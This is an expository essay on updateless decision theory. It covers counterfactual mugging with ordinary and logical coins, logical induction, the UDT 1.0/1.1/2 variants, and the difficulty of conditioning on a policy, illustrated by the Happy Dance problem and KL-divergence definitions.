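# Choosing a policy in advance when an agent is uncertain what its own computations will output

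## Background: advance choice and uncertainty about calculations

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. In the usual account, the agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is. The agent observes something, revises its probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities. An updateless agent instead uses its prior, without revising it, to work out the best response to each possible observation, and then gives the response for the observation it receives.

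This instruction is clear when the agent is uncertain only about the world, such as how a coin will land or what a box contains. It is less clear when the agent is also unsure what long calculations, including its own program, will output. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by thinking, so thinking is a way of learning, and it is no longer obvious which expectations count as the ones the agent had beforehand.

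### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

In this model, the agent is a computer program that receives an observation *o* and returns an action *a*. A policy *s* is a rule that gives an action *s(o)* for every observation the program might receive. *P* denotes the prior and *U* denotes utility. An updating agent that receives *o* returns the action with the highest E[*U* | *o*, *a*], the expected utility given the observation and the action. An updateless agent looks for the policy with the highest E[*U* | *s*], which does not condition on any observation, and then returns *s(o)*.

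Most of the time the two procedures agree. If what follows an observation depends only on the action the agent takes there, the expected utility of a policy splits into one term per observation:

E[*U* | *s*] = Σₒ *P(o)* · E[*U* | *o*, *s(o)*]

Each action appears in only one term, so choosing the best action for each observation separately also gives the largest total. The procedures can give different results when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the problems that updateless theories can handle as those in which the payoff may depend on the agent's behaviour on any input, whether or not the agent receives it.

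Problems of this sort need something in the environment that can predict what the agent would do. The oldest is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends taking both, since the contents are already in place and the clear box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about what the boxes contain, recommends taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000*q* and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000(1 − *q*) + $1,000, so evidential decision theory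 favors one box when *q* exceeds 0.5005.

An identical copy of a program can serve as its predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses two identical deterministic programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns some fixed probability *p* to the other's cooperation, values cooperation at 2*p* and defection at 2*p* + 1, and therefore defects. But identical programs must act the same way, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each.

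### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent acts before it learns what the opaque box holds. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem in which the agent learns the relevant fact first. Omega, an honest and practically infallible predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin came up tails.

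| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once the agent has seen tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The expected value of paying is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. An agent that conditions on tails considers only the tails column, where paying loses $100, so it refuses. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that causal and evidential decision theory refuse, while updateless decision theory pays. The updateless agent has no false belief about the coin. It knows that it has received the input "tails" and uses this to look up its response, but it still gives the two columns equal weight.

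Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never return, so a reputation for paying is worth nothing. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so hardly any branch of a many-branched universe contains a copy of the agent that saw it land the other way. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract in advance with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused.

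The contract points to the main argument for paying. Suppose an updating agent learns the rules the night before and can rewrite its own code. It expects a version of itself that pays to gain $4,950 on average and a version that refuses to gain nothing, so it installs the version that pays, which ignores the update. A method of choice is reflectively consistent if it does not recommend its own replacement in this way. An updateless agent meets this requirement in counterfactual mugging because it already does what its earlier self would have bound it to do, without needing contracts or foresight.

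Commenters under Nesov's post disagreed about whether that makes it rational to hand over the money. One argued that it doesn't, because the coin has already landed, the game will not recur, and paying does not raise anyone's chance of anything. Another replied that an agent that wants to be the kind that does X in situation Y should do X when Y occurs. This reply is a convincing argument for building an agent that pays, but a weaker argument for paying when the agent already exists, has seen tails, and values only what can still happen to it. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar distinction for the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. They say that many decision theorists defend defection as the rational act, but that someone writing a program that will face its own copy should not write one that defects.

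Two other cases count against choosing after the update. In a symmetric version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Agents that pay end up $9,900 richer on both heads and tails, while agents that refuse get nothing. In the second case, from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer who can read the agent's source code has a computer virus that would cost the agent at least $150 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay $100 million to disarm it. An agent that reasons causally after the release pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million, and therefore gets blackmailed. The blackmailer never targets an agent known to refuse, so in this case the policy to choose in advance is to refuse.

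A third case, invented by another commenter, can favor refusing. No-mega gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay Omega. Let *p* be the probability that the agent faces No-mega and 1 − *p* the probability that it faces Omega. At Nesov's stakes, the policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only when *p* is below about one third. The updateless answer therefore depends on the prior, and an updateless agent cannot correct a poor prior with later observations. This matters little when a sensible prior is easy to write down, as with a fair coin, but it matters much more in the cases below.

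Arbital credits Wei Dai and Nesov with inventing updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent chooses one output in UDT 1.0, a table of outputs in UDT 1.1, and a program in UDT 2.

### Uncertainty about calculations

So far we have assumed that the agent can calculate as much as it likes and lacks only observations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using a computer with an input wire and an output wire. A person who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input was determined by a coin toss they haven't seen, or because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi and they haven't worked it out. They must look at the coin to resolve the first uncertainty, but can resolve the second by calculation alone. The second kind is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematically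 determined facts that the reasoner has not yet computed.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, as it implies every mathematical truth, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory in effect assumes that the reasoner already knows every mathematical truth. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit, and knows no trick for predicting it, could sensibly bet on odd or even at equal odds. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the same intuitive answer, 0.5, for a statement about the googolth digit of pi, even though that statement is already definitely true or definitely false.

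A gambler making a single bet can treat an uncomputed digit exactly like a coin under a cup. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* objects that reasoning about such a digit seems no more confusing than reasoning about any other unknown, and in that case it is right. Uncertainty about the digit differs from uncertainty about the coin when we ask what would have happened if the fact had been different, or what the agent believed before it started to think. Choosing a policy in advance requires an answer to both questions.

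### The coin replaced by a digit

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin toss with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have given up $100 in the even case. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss is called a logical coin.

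With a real coin, Omega's prediction is well defined because Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails" and observe the output. With a digit of pi, it is less clear what Omega should run, because an agent able to compute pi will always find the digit's actual value. Nesov proposed surgery on the agent's code, in which Omega finds the expression that computes whether the digit is odd, overwrites it with the opposite value, and runs the altered program. A commenter objected that a given source code has no objective answer to "what would you do if this digit were even?", so the result depends on how Omega happens to operate. The same commenter noted that this problem disappears if Omega only considers what the program would do on being told that the digit is even, since Omega can then run the program on that input. Nesov acknowledged that surgery is harder for a pervasive fact, such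 as the oddness of 1, than for a distant digit of pi, which is confined to one part of the code.

If we set aside the predictor's method and assume that the problem makes sense, we can ask whether the agent should pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) applies the argument from reflective consistency to this question. An AI must write a program that will face the mugging with the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The AI cannot compute the digit, but the program will be able to, and the proceeds go to the AI. For this game, the AI only has to choose whether the program pays or refuses, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers odd and even equally likely, so it accepts the bet and writes a program that still pays after proving that the digit is even.

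An awkward consequence of the same argument is that the successor must give weight to a case it knows to be impossible, even though the digit may be as plain to it as 2 + 2 = 4. For every successor to satisfy its predecessor, the agent needs a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements and must choose by that prior permanently. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) starts from the same tension, between a "stupid" agent that cannot compute the outcome and ought to agree to pay, and a "smart" one. In the discussion of the 2012 post, one commenter thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer to what AI to write, but found it much harder to decide what decision theory to follow oneself. The same division arose with the ordinary coin, although there the branch that did not occur was at least possible.

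### Why thinking gets in the way

Suppose the agent wants to choose by its early beliefs. Let *q* be the probability it gave to "the digit is even" at the moment that counts as early. The policy of paying is worth 10,000(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is positive as long as *q* is below about 0.99. At *q* = 0.5 it is worth $4,950. Once the agent has computed that the digit is even, *q* is 1 and paying is worth −$100. The value of the policy therefore depends on how much the agent has calculated by the moment chosen as early.

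When the coin is ordinary, an agent can choose its policy by using every calculation and ignoring every observation. Another commenter on the 2012 post explained why this works. An updateless agent in the usual set-up has ample computing power and a fixed collection of possible worlds, so it learns from an observation only where it is in that collection. A mathematical discovery changes what the collection contains, and therefore the value of every policy. But the agent cannot ignore every calculation too, because it would then have no probabilities worth using. Even judging that a digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even requires knowing what pi is and how its digits tend to behave, and comparing two policies is also a calculation.

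So the agent wants to have thought enough for its probabilities to be sensible, but not so much that they already reflect the answer. At Nesov's stakes, any *q* under 0.99 gives the same choice, which leaves a wide margin for error. If the reward were $110, the threshold would drop to about 0.52, and an agent whose early beliefs leaned slightly the wrong way would choose differently. The agent therefore needs an account of what sensible beliefs look like partway through a calculation.

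### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues give the most developed account, which models a reasoner as a market in mathematical statements. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day *n*, between 0 and 1, is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day.

A deductive process runs alongside the market, slowly but reliably proving theorems and adding them to a published list. By day *n*, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is a procedure that sets its orders for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, which avoids a paradox raised by sentences such as "my price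 in this market is below 50 cents". A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, whereas a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unbounded but its possible losses are not. An outcome counts as possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the theorems published so far don't rule out by propositional logic. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof is published, the trader could be down 50 cents for each day it has traded. After that, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

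Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and adds them up with shrinking weights into one composite trader. It then searches each day for prices at which the composite can gain at most a tiny amount. Many properties follow from the single requirement that nobody can exploit the market:

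- The price of each statement converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.
- If an efficient procedure generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* tends to 1, however long the proofs are. The market learns the pattern long before the deductive process confirms the instances.
- Prices are calibrated. Among the statements in such a sequence that the market prices near 80%, the proportion of true ones is about 80% in the long run, if that proportion settles down at all.
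- If the truth values in a sequence look random to every efficient method, including methods that use the market's own prices, then the price on day *n* tends to the frequency of truth.

The last property matters most for the logical coin. Take the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the *n*th digit in the sequence is far too hard to compute by day *n*. If no efficient shortcut predicts these digits, a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th of them is a 7" and about 50% to "the *n*th of them is even", and it keeps such probabilities until it has the resources to compute the digit. For large *n*, there is therefore a period when the inductor has sensible beliefs about the digit but doesn't yet know it, as the mugging requires. An agent that fixes its policy during that period does pay.

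The theorems do not establish when the stretch begins. "Tends to" means that for any margin of error there is a day after which the price stays within it, but there is no bound on how late that day may be. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function can give, for every provable statement and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1, because such a function would decide which statements have proofs. A logical inductor is also not a method for making decisions, and it does not choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

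Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs. If two markets agree on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this by setting a logical inductor's price for every statement to zero on day 23, including both "even" and "odd", and the result is still a logical inductor. This is harmless for a reasoner that only wants true beliefs, because the market later recovers. But an updateless agent that had fixed its policy on day 23 would keep acting on those prices.

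## What to choose: one output, a table of outputs or a program

Each later version of UDT responds to a problem in the one before. UDT 1.1 compares whole tables of outputs instead of single outputs, and UDT 2 compares programs the agent could turn itself into.

### One output at a time

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) considers a decision program that has access to its own source code and an input *o* containing all its memories and sensory data. The program treats the universe as another program that calls it, perhaps in several places. If it returns *a* on input *o*, every part of the universe that runs it on *o* receives *a*. So does any part that runs a different program with the same outputs, such as a predictor's model of the agent.

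The program cannot be certain what follows from each output, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that supplies probabilities. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the rule. Let *E* be a complete history of how the programs the agent cares about might run, and let *M(o, a, E)* be the probability of that history if the agent returns *a* on input *o*. The agent calculates

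EUₒ(*a*) = Σ_E *M(o, a, E)* · *U(E)*

for every possible output and returns the one with the highest value.

The sum includes histories in which the agent never receives *o*. Its output on *o* can still matter there, because someone may have predicted it. UDT 1.0 therefore already pays in counterfactual mugging, which is Dai's first example. Even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, paying is better as long as it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point, since 1% of $10,000 is $100.

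An agent that keeps its prior can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best answer is always the fraction of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated would give the same answers. The updateless agent gives them because its answer to "red, red" affects its score only in histories that begin with two red balls.

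### The two-copies problem

In February 2010, Dai described a problem that UDT 1.0 can get wrong. Omega copies the agent and tells one copy "1" and the other "2". Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Copy 1 has to work out what its own output implies about copy 2's. The copies run the same program *s* on different inputs, so *s*(1) and *s*(2) may or may not be equal. Dai tries both assumptions:

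- Suppose *s*(1) = A implies *s*(2) = A. By symmetry, *s*(1) = B implies *s*(2) = B. The copies then match whatever copy 1 does, and they get nothing.
- Suppose *s*(1) = A implies *s*(2) = B. By symmetry, *s*(1) = B implies *s*(2) = A. Both outputs now appear to be worth $10, so copy 1 might as well return A. Copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also returns A, and again they get nothing.

It doesn't help to treat the other copy's output as independent. If both copies assign the same probability to the other choosing A, both pick the option they think the other is less likely to choose, so they match. If that probability is exactly one half, the two options are tied again. Each copy could toss a coin, but they would then win only half the time.

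UDT 1.1 sets the input aside and compares whole tables first:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The third and fourth tables tie. Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the table that comes first. Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both get paid. In McAllister's notation, *M* now takes a policy in place of an input and an output:

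EU(*s*) = Σ_E *M(s, E)* · *U(E)*

The agent finds the policy *s*\* with the highest value and returns *s*\*(*o*). The calculation doesn't depend on the input, so the agent can do it once and then look up its answers.

One defender of UDT 1.0 replied that it can also solve the problem, because Dai never specifies where *M* comes from. If *M* implies for copy 1 that A leads to different choices and B to matching ones, and implies the reverse for copy 2, then copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. A critic called this cheating, since a suitable *M* could make the agent return anything. The formula does permit such an *M*, but a designer would already need to know the winning table to choose it, and UDT 1.1 is a procedure for finding that table.

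Other commenters solved the problem by noticing that 1 goes naturally with A and 2 with B. Dai answered that a person can obviously find a way to win, but he wanted to know whether an algorithm could do so by reasoning only about how its outputs correlate. He concluded that it could not. UDT 1.1 still needs the copies to break the tie in the same way. Identical code guarantees this, but two agents with different code might list the tables in different orders, especially if Omega labels the agents with a spade and a club instead of numbers.

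### Whether the change matters outside coordination

An agent that chooses a policy can always choose to act as if it had updated, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, whereas an updating agent cannot always act as if it had chosen a policy. Judged by the prior, choosing a policy is therefore never worse than updating. This argument does not settle how much UDT 1.1 adds to UDT 1.0, because UDT 1.0 does not update either.

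That question came up over functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They prefer a version that chooses policies, but their paper presents a simpler one that chooses actions. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. One critic called the simpler version a downgrade from UDT 1.1. Soares replied that much of what he used to credit to choosing policies comes from not updating. For instance, an FDT agent refuses blackmail because of what refusal does in the world where nobody blackmails it.

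Another critic offered a counterexample with one agent and one predictor. The agent will learn a fact *O*, which is 0 or 1, and then take action 0 or 1. The predictor knows the agent's code but not *O*. It estimates *p*₀, the probability of action 1 if *O* = 0, and *p*₁, the probability of action 1 if *O* = 1. The agent's utility is

*p*₀ − 100(*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Suppose the predictor is accurate and the agent has to pick one action outright for each value of *O*. An agent that always takes action 0 gets 0. If it changes only its response to *O* = 0, it gets 1 − 100 = −99, and if it changes only its response to *O* = 1, it gets −100. If it changes both, it gets 1. An agent that reconsiders one response at a time can therefore stay at 0, while an agent that compares whole tables gets 1.

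Soares accepted that the original claim was wrong and made a weaker one, that choosing policies matters only in problems that can be recast as several instances of the agent coordinating before they observe anything. His first critic held a similar view, that coordination, amnesia and prediction all pose the same problem. Suppose you wake in a red or a blue room and press one of two buttons. In one case, you win $100 if a copy of you in the other room presses a different button. In the second, you win if you press a different button the next day, with no memory of the first press. In the third, you win if a predictor finds that you would have pressed a different button in the other room. The same table, which assigns a different button to each room, wins in all three cases, though only the first involves a second person. The two sides ended up disagreeing mostly about whether to call the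 other two cases multi-agent problems.

### Planning as a game with one player

*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) models problems like these as extensive-form games, a standard form in game theory. Such a game is a tree of moves, some made by the player and others determined by chance with known probabilities, and every path ends in a payoff. An information set is a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart, so the player must follow the same rule at all of them. It corresponds to an observation in the account above. A policy and the chance probabilities determine how likely each path is, so the value of every policy can be calculated.

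The tree can represent a predictor as an extra position where the agent moves. In counterfactual mugging, the agent moves if the coin lands tails, when Omega asks it for $100, and if the coin lands heads, inside Omega's simulation. Both positions belong to one information set, so the agent must give the same answer in both. Soares and Fallenstein describe refusing blackmail in the same way, with the agent acting as if it couldn't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

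The absent-minded driver is a case with no predictor at all. A driver will pass two identical exits and, at each one, will not remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Because he cannot tell the exits apart, his policy is a single number *p*, the probability of continuing at any exit he meets. Its expected value is

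(1 − *p*) · 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) · 4 + *p*² · 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest where 4 − 6*p* = 0, so he should continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he does better by randomizing.

The plan can look wrong once he is on the road. With *p* = 2/3 he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he sees an exit he might think it is the first with probability 3/5. Suppose he now chooses a new probability *r* for the rest of the drive. He calculates his expected payoff as (3/5)(4*r* − 3*r*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*r*), which is highest at *r* = 1/3. But following that policy from the start has an expected payoff of 1, so reconsidering lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn.

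The conflict disappears if he reconsiders only his choice at the present exit and assumes that he will still continue with probability 2/3 at the other. Continuing is then worth (3/5) · 2 + (2/5) · 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth (2/5) · 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study two kinds of equilibrium as alternatives to the "ex-ante optimal" plan, the one that is best at the outset.

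An equilibrium may not be the best plan. Suppose two people in separate rooms each press button 1 or button 2. They get $100 each if both press 1, $200 each if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. If each expects the other to press 1, neither gains by switching alone, even though both would do better if they both pressed 2. Comparing whole tables avoids this problem. According to *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, if all the players have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium, and it gives them the highest expected utility they can get. The result doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently.

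In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) treats single-player games as the setting where UDT really makes sense. These games have only one agent, it has no uncertainty about calculations, and the game tree shows every place where its choice has an effect. Dai's original setup was more ambitious, because the agent starts with a program for the universe and has to find those places itself.

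### The number of tables

Even in a fully specified game, comparing tables can be a lot of work. With *k* actions and *m* inputs there are *k*ᵐ tables, because each input can be assigned any of the *k* actions. The two-copies problem has 2² = 4 tables. With two actions and a ten-bit input, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ tables, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. UDT 1.0 compares only the *k* possible outputs for the input it receives.

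An agent can avoid the long search when the expected utility is a sum of one term per observation. It can then choose each entry separately, which takes *k* · *m* comparisons for the whole table. This shortcut can fail in the problems that call for UDT 1.1, because the entries affect one another. With infinitely many inputs, an agent cannot go through the tables one by one.

### Choosing a program and a time to stop thinking

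A table also omits how long the agent takes to produce its outputs, which may matter to a predictor. In one of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts "one box" only if the simulation has given that answer by then. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps to decide. If it settles on one box after 10¹⁵⁰ steps, Omega will have predicted two boxes, and the agent will miss the million dollars that a faster program with the same table would have won.

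Dai proposed UDT 2 in a January 2011 message, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. It was meant to address a problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma where agent A has 10¹⁰⁰ steps to decide and agent B has vastly more. While B works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate A and so prove what A will do. B then defects, because A's action now looks fixed.

Dai suggests that A should turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit. If B proves that A becomes K, it can also prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. Becoming K is then B's best option, even after simulating A. To reach this solution, the agents must choose among programs and count the time they spend choosing as a consequence.

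Dai's sketch has the agent interrupt its mathematical intuition at regular intervals. At each interruption, which ends at time *t*, it considers every program *T* and asks what would follow if it became *T* at time *t*. In the notation used above, it looks for the *T* with the highest value of

EUₒ(*T*, *t*) = Σ_E *M(o, T, t, E)* · *U(E)*

and returns *T(o)*. One of the programs is "think for another period and ask again", so the agent continues thinking for as long as this seems to be the best option.

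Choosing programs also lets the agent make plans that depend on calculations it hasn't done. It can adopt the program "compute the 10,000th digit of pi and pay if it is even" before it knows the digit. A table with a row for each possible result would express the same plan, but the program also does the calculation.

In the two-copies problem, both copies can turn into the program "return A on input 1, otherwise return B". This works only if the mathematical intuition assigns a high probability to the other copy becoming this program if one does, which Dai thinks is a reasonable assumption. The agent no longer needs a built-in instruction to ignore its input until the end. But the program with A and B swapped is equally good, so the copies still have to break the tie in the same way.

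Dai did not have a precise formulation of UDT 2, and when he reposted the message he wrote that he was not very happy with the idea. The sketch requires the agent to compare all programs, of which there are infinitely many, and does not explain how a bounded agent could do this during an interruption. Demski objects that the agent must rely on its early beliefs to decide how long to think. These can be inaccurate, but they must be good enough for the agent to recognize that they are poor and wait. Otherwise it may commit at the first interruption to a program that only looks good. Logical induction guarantees too little about early beliefs to ensure that the agent waits. Demski's alternative, early policy selection, fixes the short thinking time in advance, though the agent can still choose a policy of thinking longer before it acts.

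All three versions also rely on *M* to predict what would happen if the agent gave a certain output, followed a certain table or became a certain program. Dai left *M* as a placeholder. Defining it is difficult because the agent is itself a fixed program, so it will make only one of the choices it compares, and *M* must also predict the results of the others.

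## How to condition on what a program outputs

The simplest way to predict the result of a choice is to condition on that choice in a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, including the agent's own behavior. Conditioning on a statement means discarding every possibility in which it is false and scaling up the rest until their probabilities add to 1. An updating agent conditions on its observation and an action, both of which are ordinary events. An updateless agent has to condition on a response such as "pay if asked" without supposing that anyone has asked, and more than one statement could express that response.

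### Three statements about one response

Suppose the agent's program *S* might receive the observation *o* and return the action *a*. The observation can come from the agent's senses or from a long calculation. Three statements describe the response:

- "The agent receives *o* and returns *a*." This is an event, and it is false whenever *o* does not arrive.
- "If the agent receives *o*, it returns *a*." Read as a material conditional, this only denies that *o* arrives and the agent does something else, so it is true whenever *o* does not arrive.
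- "*S*(*o*) = *a*", meaning that the program returns *a* on input *o*. This is a fact about the program, and it can be true or false even if *o* never arrives.

| What happens | "*o* and *a*" | "If *o* then *a*" | "*S*(*o*) = *a*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *o* arrives and the program returns *a* | True | True | True |
| *o* arrives and the program returns something else | False | False | False |
| *o* does not arrive, but the program would have returned *a* | False | True | True |
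| *o* does not arrive, and the program would have returned something else | False | True | False |

The statements agree whenever *o* arrives, so an agent that has already updated on *o* can use any of them. They differ in worlds where *o* does not arrive, and those worlds matter in counterfactual mugging because Omega pays out only on heads.

Suppose that, before the toss, the agent thinks its program is equally likely to pay or refuse on tails, and that Omega never errs. Each combination of coin and program then has a probability of one quarter. Conditioning on each kind of statement gives these expected values:

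| Statement | Paying | Refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The coin lands tails and the agent does this" | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| "If the coin lands tails, the agent does this" | $3,300 | $3,333 | Refuse |
| "The program does this on input tails" | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |

Conditioning on the event discards heads, so it amounts to updating. The material conditional "if tails, the agent pays" discards only the case where the coin lands tails and the agent refuses. The remaining three cases are worth $10,000, $0 and −$100, an average of $3,300. But on heads, "if tails, the agent pays" and "if tails, the agent refuses" are both true, so only the fact about the program separates the programs Omega rewards from those it doesn't.

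### The Happy Dance problem

*The Happy Dance Problem* (Demski, 2017) shows that the material conditional can fail even when there is no predictor. An agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. Money without a dance is worth $1,000, money with a dance is worth $900, and no money is worth nothing. The dance has no influence on whether the money comes, so the agent should not dance. However, the agent's prior assigns probability 0.4 to money with a dance and only 0.1 to money without one.

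| Outcome | Utility | Prior | Given "if money, dance" | Given "if money, no dance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money | $0 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Money, no dance | $1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Money and a dance | $900 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | $460 | $400 | $166.67 |

Conditioning on "if money, dance" removes the outcome that had probability 0.1 and divides the other probabilities by 0.9, so the probability of money with a dance rises from 0.4 to 0.444. Conditioning on "if money, no dance" removes the outcome that had probability 0.4 and divides the others by 0.6. An agent that compares the two totals, $400 for dancing and $166.67 for not dancing, decides to dance.

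Each conditional removes only outcomes in which the money comes, so each policy appears to make the money less likely. Refusing to dance appears to lower the chance more because the agent was expecting to dance. If the chance of money stays at 0.5, as it should, dancing is worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500.

The error grows with the agent's confidence in its own behavior. Let *h* be the prior probability that it dances if it gets the money. With an even chance of money, the material conditionals give

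900*h* / (1 + *h*) for dancing and 1,000(1 − *h*) / (2 − *h*) for not dancing.

Dancing comes out ahead whenever *h* is above about 0.54. An agent that expects to dance therefore dances because it expected to.

One could avoid the calculation by adding a variable for the policy and writing down the probability of each outcome given each policy. Demski calls this cheating, because whoever writes down those probabilities must already know how to condition on a policy. Writing E[*U* | *s*] assumes the same knowledge. Demski suspects that this shortcut kept researchers from noticing that updateless choice is hard to define even when the agent has no uncertainty about calculations.

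### Changing as little as possible

Scott Garrabrant had earlier suggested another way to suppose that the agent follows a policy, which became known as conditioning on conditionals. The agent raises the probability of *a* given *o* to 1 and otherwise changes its beliefs as little as possible. Garrabrant measured the change from the prior *P* to a new distribution *Q* by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

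D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σᵢ *P*(*i*) log [*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)]

This is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Two features of the formula complicate the definition. Swapping *P* and *Q* usually changes the result. Also, D(*P*‖*Q*) is infinite if *Q* assigns zero probability to something that has positive probability under *P*, so *Q* can only approach certainty through a limit.

Garrabrant compared three definitions on a small example with two observations, *o*₁ and *o*₂, and two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Each of the four combinations has a prior probability of 1/4, and we suppose the agent does *a*₁ if it observes *o*₁.

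| Quantity to minimize | Constraint | New probability of *o*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| D(*Q*‖*P*) | *Q* gives *a*₁ probability 1, given *o*₁ | 1/3 |
| D(*P*‖*Q*) | *Q* gives *a*₁ probability *x*, given *o*₁, as *x* approaches 1 | 1/2 |
| D(*P*‖*Q*) | *Q* gives "*o*₁ and not *a*₁" probability *x*, as *x* approaches 0 | 1/3 |

Where the answer is 1/3, the definition removes "*o*₁ and *a*₂" and divides its probability equally among the other three combinations, which is the same as conditioning on the material conditional. Where the answer is 1/2, the definition moves all of that probability to "*o*₁ and *a*₁" and changes nothing under *o*₂.

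D(*P*‖*Q*) splits into a part that depends on how likely each observation is and a part that depends on what happens after each observation. A constraint on the action given *o*₁ restricts only what happens after the observation, so the first part can be zero if every observation keeps its prior probability.

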